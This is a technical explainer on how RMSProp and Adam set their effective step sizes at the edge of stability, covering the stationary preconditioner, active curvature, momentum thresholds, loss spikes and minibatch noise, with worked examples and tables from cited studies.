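minimise tr(P) + (1/η²)·∇LᵀP⁻¹∇L over diagonal matrices P with no negative entries

subject to H ⪯ 2P

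The constraint means that 2P − H has no negative eigenvalues. This is equivalent to the stability condition that the effective sharpness is at most 2.

The trace tr(P) is the sum of the diagonal entries of P, and each entry is the inverse of an effective step size. Minimising the trace alone would maximise the harmonic mean of the step sizes, as Damian also describes it. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest values. For example, raising a step size from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the trace by 500, while raising one from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it by 5.

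In the second term, ∇LᵀP⁻¹∇L is the rate at which the loss would fall if the weights followed the preconditioned gradient in very small steps. An optimiser should make this rate large, but the quantity being minimised includes it, so the term shortens the steps, especially for parameters with steep slopes.

In terms of the step sizes s_i, the whole objective is

Σ (1/s_i + s_i·g_i²/η²)

Without the constraint, each term of this sum is smallest at s_i = η/|g_i|, the step size RMSProp would have if only the slope along the averaged path contributed to ν. Curvature enters the programme only through the constraint.

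The proof relies on Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly a constraint pushes a solution away from where it would otherwise be. If Z is the matrix of multipliers for the stability constraint and p_i is the ith diagonal entry of P, the solution must satisfy

1 − g_i²/(η²p_i²) − 2Z_ii = 0

Since ηp_i = √ν_i, this is the stationarity equation for ν, with Z_ii = 2σ_i²/η². The oscillation therefore acts as the multiplier. It is zero if the step sizes would be stable without it, and otherwise it grows until ν is large enough to restore stability. RMSProp itself only averages squared gradients, and the programme describes the value of ν that this averaging reaches.

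For small problems, a standard solver can find P. The Hessian H of a network is too large to store, so Cohen and colleagues use an iterative method that needs only products of H with vectors. They have not proved that the method converges, but it did in their experiments. If it converges to a P that passes a stability test, that P is guaranteed to solve the programme.

### A special case: parameters that do not interact

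If the Hessian is diagonal, the programme splits into one small problem per parameter. Let h_i be the curvature along parameter i. The constraint then says that s_i may not exceed 2/h_i. The objective prefers η/|g_i| and gets worse as s_i moves away from it in either direction, so the solution is

s_i = min(2/h_i, η/|g_i|)

If the curvature is zero or negative, there is no stability limit and the step size is η/|g_i|.

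Suppose two parameters of a network have h = (400, 4) and g = (0.1, 0.1) at some point in training, with η = 0.01. For the first parameter, the stability limit is 2/400 = 0.005 and the gradient-size step is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, so curvature determines its step size, which is 0.005. For the second, the limit is 2/4 = 0.5 and the gradient-size step is again 0.1, so gradient size determines its step size, which is 0.1.

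For the first parameter, √ν = η/s₁ = 2, so ν = 4. The slope contributes 0.01 of this and oscillation the remaining 3.99. The parameter swings about 0.005 to either side of its average position. For the second parameter, which does not oscillate, ν = 0.01, all of it from the slope.

Doubling η to 0.02 leaves the first step size at 0.005 but doubles the second to 0.2. The second parameter reaches its own stability limit at η = 0.05, and above that neither step size depends on η. Parameter i reaches its limit at η = 2|g_i|/h_i, so at a single learning rate, some parameters' step sizes can depend on η while others' don't.

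Scalar RMSProp would use a step size of 0.005 for both parameters here. RMSProp gives the second parameter a step 20 times as long, which is the benefit of separate step sizes.

### When parameters interact

No real network has a diagonal Hessian. The simplest case with interaction is

H = [[a, b], [b, a]]

where a is the curvature along each parameter and b, which may be negative, measures how much the slope along one parameter changes when the other moves. To isolate the effect of curvature, leave out the gradient term and minimise tr(P) alone. The matrix 2P − H has no negative eigenvalues when both 2p₁ − a and 2p₂ − a are non-negative and

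(2p₁ − a)·(2p₂ − a) ≥ b²

For a fixed product, the sum of two positive numbers is smallest when they are equal. Therefore 2p₁ − a = 2p₂ − a = |b|, and

p₁ = p₂ = (a + |b|)/2

Both parameters get a step size of 2/(a + |b|). With a = 10 and b = 9, this is 2/19 ≈ 0.105. If RMSProp responded only to the diagonal of the Hessian, the step size would be 2/10 = 0.2. That would be unstable, because the curvature is 19 in the direction in which both parameters increase together, so each step would multiply a displacement in that direction by −2.8.

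The gradients contain this information because the parameters move at the same time. At η = 0.01, both parameters swing together between 0.005 and −0.005. When both are at 0.005, the slope along the first is 10 × 0.005 + 9 × 0.005 = 0.095, where the first term comes from its own displacement and the second from the other parameter's. RMSProp averages the square of this slope, so √ν is 0.095 and the step size is 0.01/0.095 ≈ 0.105. If b were −9, the parameters would swing in opposite directions and the slopes would be the same size.

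With more parameters of positive curvature, p_i is half the sum of the absolute values in row i of the Hessian, if some pattern of swings makes all the interactions reinforce each other. In one block of Liu, Bansal and colleagues' regression, each row sums to 50, which explains why Adam's step sizes there settled around 2/50 = 0.04.

If no pattern of swings makes all the interactions reinforce each other, some of them cancel and longer steps are stable. Finding the pattern that reinforces them most is closely related to max-cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the greatest total weight. Here the nodes are parameters, and the two groups swing in opposite directions on the same step. Max-cut is hard to solve exactly, but it has a well-known convex approximation. Cohen and colleagues point out that minimising tr(P) under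 the stability constraint is the dual of that approximation, a companion problem with the same optimal value.

### Comparison with Newton's method

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by H⁻¹, which reaches the minimum of a quadratic loss with positive curvature in one step. If P could be any matrix rather than a diagonal one, and H had no negative eigenvalues, minimising tr(P) alone would give P = H/2. The step would then be −2H⁻¹∇L, which has the same direction as Newton's step but is twice as long, so every direction would be exactly at its stability limit.

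When the Hessian is diagonal and η is large, RMSProp's step sizes are close to those of Newton's method, at 2/h_i compared with 1/h_i. Oscillation then makes ν proportional to the square of the curvature, so dividing by the square root of ν corrects fully for curvature. Under the Fisher interpretation, ν is instead proportional to the curvature itself.

When parameters interact, the restriction to diagonal matrices can remove RMSProp's whole advantage over gradient descent. The Hessian with diagonal entries a = 10 and off-diagonal entries b = 9 has curvature 19 when the parameters move together and 1 when they move in opposite directions. Newton's method corrects for both. RMSProp has a step size for each parameter but none for combinations of parameters, so it ends up with 2/19 for each, the same as gradient descent with the largest stable step. The distance from the minimum along the flatter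 direction then shrinks by only about 10% per step.

### How good are these step sizes?

Cohen and colleagues compared three preconditioners at the weights that RMSProp's central flow passed through:

- the stationary preconditioner
- the one obtained by minimising tr(P) alone
- gradient descent with the largest stable step, 2/S, for every parameter

They measured how fast each would lower the loss at that moment, given by ∇LᵀP⁻¹∇L, at several learning rates. Minimising tr(P) alone gave much faster progress than gradient descent and was always faster than the stationary preconditioner. The stationary preconditioner was usually faster than gradient descent but sometimes slower, particularly at small learning rates. *Part III* of their companion site therefore calls the gradient term "a harmful presence" in RMSProp's strategy.

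The diagonal example shows the same pattern. In the table, only the learning rate varies, while h = (400, 4) and g = (0.1, 0.1) stay fixed. The last column gives the rate of loss decrease divided by the rate for gradient descent with step size 0.005.

| Learning rate η | First step size | Second step size | Speed relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
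| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 50.5 |

Minimising tr(P) alone gives step sizes of 0.005 and 0.5 at every learning rate η, so the relative speed is always 50.5. RMSProp reaches this speed only when η is large enough for both parameters to be at their stability limits.

In the first row neither parameter is at its limit, but RMSProp can also be slower than gradient descent at the edge of stability. If the second parameter had a gradient of 1 instead of 0.1 at η = 0.001, its step size would be 0.001, a fifth of what gradient descent would use, even though its curvature would allow 0.5. The gradient term reduces the step size most for parameters with steep slopes and little curvature, which are the ones that could make the most progress.

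The gradient term has a factor of 1/η², so it matters less as the learning rate η grows. Cohen and colleagues found that the stationary preconditioner gets closer to the version without this term at larger η. In the limit, the step sizes no longer depend on η, and doubling η quadruples every ν. This is the many-parameter counterpart of the 2/S rule in Scalar RMSProp. However, this simple rule applies at large η, where the central flow it is derived from is less accurate.

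The speed comparison evaluates all three preconditioners along the path that RMSProp took, even though the other two would have led to different weights. It also treats a longer step as a proportionally larger gain. For a parameter with almost no curvature, minimising tr(P) alone allows an almost unlimited step, and the slope measured at the current weights may not continue that far.

### Predicting training without tracking ν

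If ν is always at its stationary value, there is no need to track it as a separate variable. Cohen and colleagues substitute the stationary preconditioner into the central flow and get what they call the stationary flow:

dw/dt = −P̄(w)⁻¹·(∇L + ½∇⟨Σ, H⟩)

Here P̄(w) is the stationary preconditioner at weights w, and ⟨Σ, H⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the oscillation covariance Σ and the Hessian H. The gradient of ⟨Σ, H⟩, with Σ held fixed, gives the push towards lower curvature from oscillating.

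To test this flow, they first took the weights at various points along the central flow and predicted from the weights alone, without ν, how fast the loss was falling. These predictions were accurate, which is good evidence that the current weights contain most of the information in ν. When they then ran the stationary flow on its own, it followed RMSProp tolerably well over moderate periods, but less accurately than the full central flow did.

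The stationary flow is accurate only after ν has settled, so it doesn't apply early in training and may not apply when gradients change quickly. A small β2 helps ν settle, but Cohen and colleagues expect the central flow to fail when β2 is close to zero. RMSProp then approaches sign descent, and its preconditioner changes too fast for the stability analysis to apply. Even at ordinary settings, the central flow is somewhat less accurate for RMSProp than for gradient descent, as measured by the distance between the optimiser's weights and the flow's.

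All these results come from full-batch training of small networks. Damian lists as open questions whether similar arguments can produce a central flow for stochastic gradient descent and when such a flow exists.

### Curvature differs between the blocks of a Transformer

RMSProp gains more from separate step sizes when curvature differs between individual parameters than when it differs between combinations of parameters. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* found that, on random quadratic losses, Adam's preconditioner improved the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature) when the Hessian was nearly diagonal, but Adam did worse than gradient descent when the Hessian was dense.

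The same thesis finds that network Hessians, which are far from random, become nearly block-diagonal during training, with strong interactions inside each block and weak ones between blocks. In most layers, a block contains the weights that feed into one neuron. In the query and key matrices of a Transformer, which determine how much each position in a text attends to the others, a block corresponds to one attention head. Interactions inside a block still affect the step sizes, as in the two-parameter example, but the step sizes of different blocks can be largely independent.

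In the earlier paper *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that curvature differs greatly between the parts of a Transformer. They first compared the full set of Hessian eigenvalues in Transformers and convolutional networks and found no difference that could explain why Adam helps Transformers so much more. They then divided each network into blocks, such as the embedding layer or one query matrix, and estimated the eigenvalues of each block separately. The blocks had similar eigenvalues in convolutional networks but very different ones in every Transformer they examined. On their scale, the average distance between blocks before training was about 0.1 for convolutional networks, 53 for BERT, 83 for GPT-2 and 286 for a Vision Transformer. Stochastic gradient descent fell further behind Adam as this distance increased.

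They checked the explanation on two quadratic losses with the same nine eigenvalues in different arrangements:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different blocks | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4,998, 4,999, 5,000 | Adam much faster than gradient descent |
| Similar blocks | 1, 99, 4,998 | 2, 100, 4,999 | 3, 101, 5,000 | Adam and gradient descent similar |

The convex programme is consistent with this result. In the first arrangement, minimising tr(P) gives step sizes of about 2/5,000 in the third block, 2/100 in the second and around 1 in the first. In the second arrangement, every block contains a direction with curvature near 5,000, so no block can have large step sizes for all of its parameters.

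However, Zhang and colleagues did not test the stationary preconditioner. Their theory covers a version of Adam that takes ν from the first gradient and never updates it. This version raised the condition number inside each block from at most 3 to around 20, but reduced the much larger differences between blocks. In the second and third blocks of the first arrangement, the curvature is almost the same in every direction, so minimising tr(P) would give nearly equal step sizes and avoid most of this increase.

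Differences between blocks can also vary within the same architecture. In a pretrained GPT-2 model, the average distance was 19 instead of 83, and stochastic gradient descent reached a similar loss to Adam in fine-tuning, though more slowly. Zhang and colleagues say block differences are one important cause of Adam's advantage, but don't claim they are the only one.

If most of the useful variation in curvature lies between blocks, one step size per block might be enough. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* describes Adam-mini, an optimiser based on this idea. It uses far fewer step sizes than Adam and half as much memory for its running averages, and it performs as well. Adam stores two averages per parameter, m and ν, so halving this memory means removing almost all of the separate values of ν. Adam's ν does vary within a block, but this variation seems to contribute little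 to its performance.

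## Is the largest curvature held at the stability limit, or the curvature along the step?

The formulas for the step sizes at the edge of stability all assume that the effective sharpness stays at 2. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues had already seen it settle slightly above 2 for RMSProp, and the gap can become much larger. Yiman Fong and Heng Yang trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch RMSProp with β2 = 0.999. In *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, they report a median effective sharpness of 3.35 between steps 3,000 and 6,000. In a longer run, the median between steps 20,000 and 30,000 was 8.16. At that sharpness, a displacement along the most sharply curved direction would grow sevenfold at every step if ν were fixed, yet training continued normally.

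Fong and Yang argue that RMSProp and Adam instead regulate the curvature along the optimiser's own step, which they call the active curvature. Its median was 2.02 in both runs.

### When a step raises the loss

Without momentum, RMSProp's step is −P⁻¹g. It changes the loss by exactly

change = −gᵀP⁻¹g + ½·gᵀP⁻¹H̄P⁻¹g

where H̄ is an average of the Hessian along the step, with more weight on the beginning. The first term is the gain from moving downhill and the second is the effect of curvature. Dividing the curvature term by the slope term, without the ½, gives

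A′ = gᵀP⁻¹H̄P⁻¹g / gᵀP⁻¹g

change = ½·gᵀP⁻¹g·(A′ − 2)

For any twice-differentiable loss, a step raises the loss exactly when A′ is above 2, because gᵀP⁻¹g is positive whenever the gradient is nonzero. The active curvature A is the same ratio with H, the Hessian at the start of the step, in place of H̄. A and A′ are equal on a quadratic loss. On other losses, their relative difference is at most proportional to η if the Hessian changes smoothly and the curvature along the step is not close to zero.

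The active curvature A is also an average of the effective curvatures in all directions, weighted by how much of the preconditioned gradient lies in each, so it never exceeds the effective sharpness. For example, if one direction has an effective curvature of 6 and 1% of the weight, and all the others have an effective curvature of 2, the effective sharpness is 6 but the active curvature is only 2.04.

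On a quadratic loss, the step that lowers the loss most along a given direction has an active curvature A of 1, so a value of 2 is not ideal.

### A direction with no gradient

Fong and Yang give an example with two parameters, a and b, that don't interact, to show how the effective sharpness can mislead. Parameter a starts at 1, while b starts at its minimum, so b has no gradient and never moves. Its ν therefore shrinks by a factor of β2 at every step.

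Suppose both parameters have curvature 1 and start with ν = 1, with η = 0.001, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. After about 15,200 steps, √ν for b is below 0.0005, so the effective curvature along b is above 2, and it keeps rising towards η/ε = 100,000. The effective sharpness is at least as large as the effective curvature along b, but b has zero weight in the active curvature because the optimiser never takes a step along b.

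The example works only because b is exactly at its minimum. With a fixed preconditioner and an effective sharpness above 2, gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges from almost every starting point. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, prove that this sharp cutoff is specific to methods that measure distance with an inner product, including gradient descent with a fixed diagonal preconditioner. So in a real network, a direction can't stay above the limit for long without starting to oscillate and raising ν.

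However, the direction with the largest effective curvature can change from step to step. Fong and Yang ran Adam on a quadratic with 100 parameters that did not interact. Each parameter's effective curvature fluctuated around its threshold, and the highest one at any moment determined the effective sharpness. It usually belonged to a parameter whose gradient had become small. If ten parameters are each above the threshold half the time, independently, then at least one is above it in all but about one step in a thousand.

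### Momentum raises the limit

The bowl shows where Adam's higher threshold, 38 at the default β1 = 0.9, comes from. Let s be a fixed effective step size, and suppose x jumps between a and −a, neither growing nor shrinking. The gradient alternates between Sa and −Sa, so the momentum average alternates too, with some size M. Each update mixes the old average, which has the opposite sign, with the new gradient:

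M = −β1·M + (1 − β1)·Sa

M = Sa·(1 − β1)/(1 + β1)

To cross from a to −a, the step sM has to equal 2a. Therefore

sS = 2·(1 + β1)/(1 − β1)

Momentum raises the limit because it averages out most of a gradient that keeps changing sign, leaving a nineteenth of it at β1 = 0.9. A gradient that keeps its sign also keeps its full size, so momentum lets Adam use step sizes up to 19 times as large along gently sloping directions. The exact threshold depends on how an optimiser applies momentum. For NAdam, a variant that gives the newest gradient extra weight, it is only 13.57.

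Adam has a steady state like RMSProp's. If x alternates between a and −a, then √ν = Sa, and setting the effective step size η/√ν to its stability limit 38/S gives a = η/38. The effective step size is again independent of η, and the oscillation is 19 times smaller than RMSProp's. Fong and Yang prove that this two-step cycle exists whenever ε is small enough for the effective step size to reach the limit.

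For Adam, the active curvature includes the factor (1 − β1)/(1 + β1), so its threshold is 2 for every β1. But the exact rule for when a step raises the loss doesn't apply with momentum, because Adam steps along m, its running average of gradients, instead of the current gradient.

### What the theorems prove

The strongest results concern rank-one quadratics, whose loss depends on a single combination of the parameters. The gradient then lies in one direction, so the active curvature equals the effective sharpness. For RMSProp, Fong and Yang prove explicit bounds on how many steps this value can stay below 2 − δ or above 2 + δ, for any δ > 0. The proof assumes that ε is small enough and that the parameter never lands exactly on the minimum.

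Less can be proved with momentum. At Adam's default settings and with small ε, the active curvature cannot remain below about 1.991 forever. Above 2, the outcome depends on the direction of the momentum, which may carry the parameter towards the minimum even though the step size is unstable. From some starting points, this continues indefinitely.

The effective sharpness and the active curvature can differ on a quadratic whose parameters don't interact. At the default settings, the active curvature cannot remain above 2 + δ forever unless the weights converge to the minimum. Fong and Yang also prove that, with two parameters, it cannot stay below a cutoff of at least 1.9.

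For general losses, their theorem covers only RMSProp. Under the theorem, A′ cannot settle permanently above or below a band around 2, whose width is proportional to ε/η, because of the feedback already seen in the bowl. The theorem doesn't limit how far A′ may swing, so a value that alternated between 0 and 10 would satisfy it.

It also assumes that the gradient grows without limit far from the origin and that no minimum is flat in any direction. Networks often violate these assumptions. Even the two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² violates the second, because its minima form a curve. For networks, the evidence that the active curvature stays near 2 is therefore experimental.

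### Measurements on networks

The table shows medians from the later part of full-batch training, with both quantities scaled so that their threshold is 2. GPT-2 medium is a language model with 355 million parameters. Fong and Yang trained it on only 64 fixed sequences to make computing full-batch gradients feasible.

| Network | β1 | Effective sharpness | Active curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 3.35 | 2.02 |
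| Fully connected | 0.9 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected, η = 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 0.9 | 5.07 | 1.97 |
| ResNet | 0 | 2.89 | 2.02 |
| ResNet | 0.9 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| Vision Transformer | 0 | 2.39 | 2.02 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.9 | 1.99 | 1.96 |
| LSTM | 0 | 2.46 | 2.10 |
| LSTM | 0.9 | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0 | 2.76 | 2.14 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.9 | 1.91 | 1.82 |

Without momentum, the effective sharpness is clearly above 2 in every network. With β1 = 0.9, the two measures usually agree to within about 5%. The exception with a large effective sharpness, at η = 0.01, reached only 64% accuracy on its training images instead of 99.6%. The challenge to the largest-curvature account therefore applies mainly to RMSProp, the algorithm for which Cohen and colleagues derived their formulas.

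The LSTM with momentum fits neither account well. Its effective sharpness was close to the threshold, but its active curvature was only 1.47, and Fong and Yang think it had not yet reached the edge of stability. They also compared ten variants of Adam on the fully connected network, and the active curvature stayed near 2 in eight of them. It stayed at 1.76 for Adam with a penalty on large weights added to the loss, and it reached 2 only late in the run for a version of RMSProp that applies momentum after the preconditioner. With minibatches and β1 = 0.9, both measures fell well below 2.

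### Gradient reversal

The active curvature also predicts how successive gradients relate to each other. On a quadratic loss, an RMSProp step changes the gradient from g to g′ = g − HP⁻¹g, which gives

gᵀP⁻¹g′ / gᵀP⁻¹g = 1 − A

At A = 2 the right-hand side is −1, so the new gradient has a component equal and opposite to the old gradient. The new gradient is exactly the reverse of the old one if the effective curvature is the same in every direction where the gradient is nonzero. Fong and Yang tested this in a smaller network, changing the momentum, β2, the learning rate, the dataset and other settings one at a time. In all sixteen runs, the median cosine between successive gradients was between −0.89 and −1.

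In GPT-2 medium without momentum, the cosine was below −0.5 on about 90% of steps. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, this happened on 61% to 78% of steps, depending on the phase of training. With β2 = 0.95, a common choice for language models, it happened on 19% of steps early in training and 2% after step 12,000. Reversal is therefore common but not universal in full-batch training.

The optimiser can still make progress when its gradients keep reversing, because it can hop between the walls of a valley while slowly moving along it. For the fully connected network, the loss at the midpoint between successive weights was about half the loss at the weights themselves with RMSProp, and about two thirds with Adam. The extra loss from hopping stayed constant for most of training, while the overall loss fell at least sixfold.

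### A property of the loss or of the optimiser?

The idea of measuring curvature along the step predates this work. Mishkin, Khaled and colleagues (2024), in *Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods*, call a function M(x, y) a directional smoothness if it satisfies

L(y) ≤ L(x) + ⟨∇L(x), y − x⟩ + ½M(x, y)·‖y − x‖²

for all x and y. A gradient descent step from x to y is then certain to lower the loss if η < 2/M. The tightest such M depends only on the loss at the two points and the gradient at x, and it turns the inequality into an equality when the curvature term is positive. If we replace the squared distance ‖d‖² with dᵀPd, this tightest value is A′ for an RMSProp step.

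Mishkin and colleagues wanted to use M to choose good step sizes. The ideal choice, η = 1/M, requires solving an equation for η, because M depends on the endpoint y, which depends on η. They stress that adapting to directional smoothness is different from adapting to past gradients, which is what AdaGrad does. Fong and Yang's results suggest that RMSProp nevertheless controls directional smoothness by responding to past gradients.

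This may be less surprising than it sounds. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss falls exactly when the tightest directional smoothness is below 2/η. If the loss falls at first and then goes up and down while the gradient stays nonzero, the directional smoothness must rise to 2/η and hover around it, "almost by definition". The same follows for RMSProp from the formula for the change in loss. A value of A′ near 2 means only that each step changes the loss little compared with gᵀP⁻¹g, and doesn't explain why the gradients stay large.

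In the valley from the analysis of Scalar RMSProp, the active curvature can also be well below 2 at the edge of stability. The curvature across the valley is 200, η = 0.001, and the floor slopes gently. In every row of the table, the effective step size is 0.01 and the effective sharpness is exactly 2.

| Slope along the floor | Slope across the valley | Share of squared gradient across | Active curvature |
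|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100% | 2 |
| 0.06 | 0.08 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 0.09 | 0.044 | 19% | 0.38 |

Here the effective sharpness determines the step size, while the active curvature depends on how much of the gradient comes from oscillation. The faster the optimiser moves down the valley relative to its oscillation, the further the active curvature falls below 2. The theorem for general losses does not apply, because the valley floor slopes down forever.

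The active curvature is therefore not a property of the loss alone. It depends on the Hessian, on ν and on where the optimiser is in its oscillation. For Scalar RMSProp, we can remove ν by solving A = 2 for the step size:

η/√ν = 2/κ, where κ = gᵀHg/‖g‖²

The loss and the current weights determine κ, the curvature along the gradient, but we have to evaluate κ at the oscillating weights. At their average position, the gradient points along the valley floor, so κ = 0 and the formula gives no finite step size. The sharpness S is 200 at both the oscillating weights and their average position.

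In gradient descent, at least, the largest curvature reaches the stability limit first. Islamov and colleagues found that the directional smoothness stays near zero until the sharpness crosses 2/η, then climbs towards the same value. Crossing the limit starts the oscillation, which gradually turns the gradient towards the most sharply curved direction. On this reading, the active-curvature account refines the largest-stable-step account by adding what happens after the limit takes effect.

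An effective sharpness of 8.16 is harder to reconcile with that account. If there were only one step size, that step size would be about four times the 2/S that the formula predicts. Part of the excess may arise because different directions have the largest effective curvature at different steps. If the effective curvatures of two directions alternate between 1 and 3, with one at 3 whenever the other is at 1, each averages 2 but the larger is always 3. The central flow describes averages, so it could still be correct here. The measurements on networks record the largest value at each step, not the average along each direction, so they can't show how much of the excess this explains.

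### A rod instead of a point

Cohen and colleagues' central flow does not include momentum. Eric Regis and Sinho Chewi developed a flow that does in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*. They treat two successive positions of the optimiser as the ends of a rod, and follow the rod's midpoint and half-length δ instead of a single point. For gradient descent with one parameter and step size s, the half-length satisfies

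change in δ² = (s²/4)·(g₊² + g₋²) − 2δ²

where g₊ and g₋ are the gradients at the two ends. This equation is exact, and the flow comes from treating the changes as continuous. In a bowl with the midpoint at its minimum, the gradients are Sδ and −Sδ, and the right-hand side becomes (½s²S² − 2)·δ². The rod grows when sS is above 2 and shrinks when it is below. The central flow assumes that the effective sharpness stays at its threshold, whereas in the rod flow this follows from the equations.

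For Adam, each end of the rod represents both the weights and the momentum, because they oscillate together. The rod does not include the second-moment average ν, because squaring the gradients removes their alternating signs. The model predicts the averaged path, the size of the oscillation, and an effective sharpness that settles at 2(1 + β1)/(1 − β1).

Regis and Chewi tested this with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, all trained full-batch on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The effective sharpness in the flow settled at the predicted threshold, and the flow stayed several orders of magnitude closer to Adam's averaged path than a flow without oscillation. But they started each flow only after training had settled at the edge of stability, and the three runs used β1 = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 instead of the default 0.9. The flow became less accurate at larger values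 of β1, possibly because the weights then repeat every four steps instead of every two.

### When ν lags behind

The effective step size can follow the stability limit only as fast as ν can change. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes many sudden jumps in training loss to this delay. When gradients shrink quickly, the newest ones contribute almost nothing to ν, so it decays by a factor of about β2 per step. ν keeps decaying after the effective sharpness crosses the stability threshold, until the gradients grow large enough to raise it again.

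They demonstrated this with Adam on the loss ½θ², with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99. The effective sharpness crossed its threshold of 38 at step 782, but ν kept falling until step 845. If √ν fell by 0.5% per step over that period, the effective sharpness would have ended about 37% above the threshold. The loss spiked, ν rose sharply, and the optimiser became stable again. The curvature of this loss is constant, so rising curvature cannot have caused the spike. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, ν responded almost immediately and there were only small oscillations.

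In networks, the loss did not always spike when the largest curvature crossed the threshold. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network to fit a sum of two sine waves. The effective sharpness exceeded its threshold at ten points, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the effective curvature along the gradient also exceeded the threshold. They measure this curvature along the unpreconditioned gradient, but it otherwise closely resembles the active curvature. On another task, the effective sharpness crossed the threshold at step 179, but the spike began at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient crossed it too.

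They found the same pattern in a Transformer with 10 million parameters, trained on synthetic reasoning problems with minibatches of 2,048 sequences. Minibatch noise made single measurements unreliable, so they looked for three consecutive steps above the threshold. This rule matched all seven spikes. Before each spike, the ν of the embedding and attention value weights had been shrinking to about 0.999 times its previous value at each step, and 0.999 is the value of β2. In a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering β2 made spikes less frequent.

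Bai and colleagues prove their account only for a one-parameter quadratic, and they acknowledge that changes in curvature probably contribute to spikes in large models. Lowering β2 also helps keep the step size close to 2/S only up to a point. Islamov and colleagues found that when β2 is very small, RMSProp's effective sharpness no longer settles at its usual threshold.

### Why the weights stay bounded

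A lagging ν could in principle let the weights diverge before ν catches up. Two 2026 analyses of full-batch RMSProp rule this out for certain convex losses. Both add the constant ε to √ν, so the effective step size cannot exceed η/ε.

*Global Stability and Step Size Robustness of RMSProp* (Dimitrieski, Honecker and colleagues, 2026) proves that RMSProp converges to the minimum from any starting point if η < 2ε/Smax, for losses whose curvature in every direction stays between some positive minimum and a maximum Smax. Under this condition, even the largest possible step size, η/ε, is below the stability limit. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and Smax = 200, η would have to be below 10⁻¹⁰, ten million times smaller than the common setting of 0.001. A second result, more relevant to practice, is that the weights stay bounded under any schedule that keeps the learning rate between two positive values.

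*The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues, 2026) reports that the minimum of a quadratic loss is unstable once η exceeds 2ε/S, because ν shrinks near it and the steps become too long. Some runs that start arbitrarily close to the minimum therefore move away. The paper also reports that every run eventually enters a region around the minimum and stays there. The region's size is proportional to η in the weights and to η² in ν, which matches the bowl, where x = ±η/2 and ν = S²η²/4. Gradient descent has no similar mechanism to keep runs near an unstable minimum.

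Inside this region, the weights can alternate between two points, move around closed curves or move chaotically. Loh and colleagues prove that the two-step cycles exist at every learning rate above the threshold, and they found the other two behaviours in examples with two to five parameters. The oscillation is bounded in all these cases, but the effective step sizes need not settle at fixed values.

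## What do the step sizes track when gradients come from small batches?

Nearly all the evidence for the stability limit comes from full-batch training, in which ν contains no minibatch noise. With minibatches, noise can make up almost all of ν. The effective step size may then depend mainly on how much gradients vary between training examples.

### How much of ν is noise

In the comparison with the Fisher matrix, the expected squared minibatch gradient of a parameter at fixed weights was

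μ² + σ²/B

where μ is the mean gradient over all training examples, σ² the variance between examples and B the batch size. To derive this, write the minibatch gradient as μ + e, where e is the average of B independent errors. Its square is

(μ + e)² = μ² + 2μe + e²

The errors average to zero, so the middle term also averages to zero. Averaging B independent errors divides their variance by B, so the average of e² is σ²/B.

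Which of the two parts determines the step size depends on B. Suppose μ = 0.1, σ = 1.6 and η = 0.001.

| Batch size | μ² | σ²/B | Share of noise in ν | Effective step size | Effect of doubling μ | Effect of doubling σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 99.6% | 0.0006 | −0.6% | −50% |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 0.0045 | −21% | −46% |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.0089 | −46% | −21% |

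The last two columns show how the effective step size would change. At batch size 1, it depends almost entirely on noise rather than the steepness of the loss. At 1,024, steepness matters more than noise. The two contribute equally at B = σ²/μ², which is 256 here but differs between parameters.

The example keeps the weights fixed, but in training they move while ν averages the squared gradients, so ν also includes the oscillation seen in full-batch training. In *ZEMA*, Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026) group this oscillation with all other variation of the mean gradient across steps, including slower drift. A larger batch directly shrinks only the noise part, σ²/B.

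### Noise and curvature in one bowl

Noise also shakes the weights, so curvature can affect ν even when the optimiser is stable. Consider a bowl with curvature S in which every gradient has an error e of variance σ²/B. If β2 is close to 1, the effective step size s = η/√ν is nearly constant, and each step gives

x ← (1 − sS)·x − s·e

The parameter jitters around the minimum. Its variance stops changing when

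Var(x) = (1 − sS)²·Var(x) + s²σ²/B

The mean gradient at x is Sx, so the jitter adds S²·Var(x) to ν. Solving for Var(x) and adding the noise itself gives

ν = (σ²/B)·2/(2 − sS)

Since ν also equals η²/s², the effective step size satisfies

s = q·√(1 − sS/2), where q = η√B/σ

Here q is the step size that noise alone would produce. With S = 200, the largest stable step is 0.01.

| Step size from noise alone, q | Actual effective step size, s |
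|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| 0.01 | 0.0062 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 |

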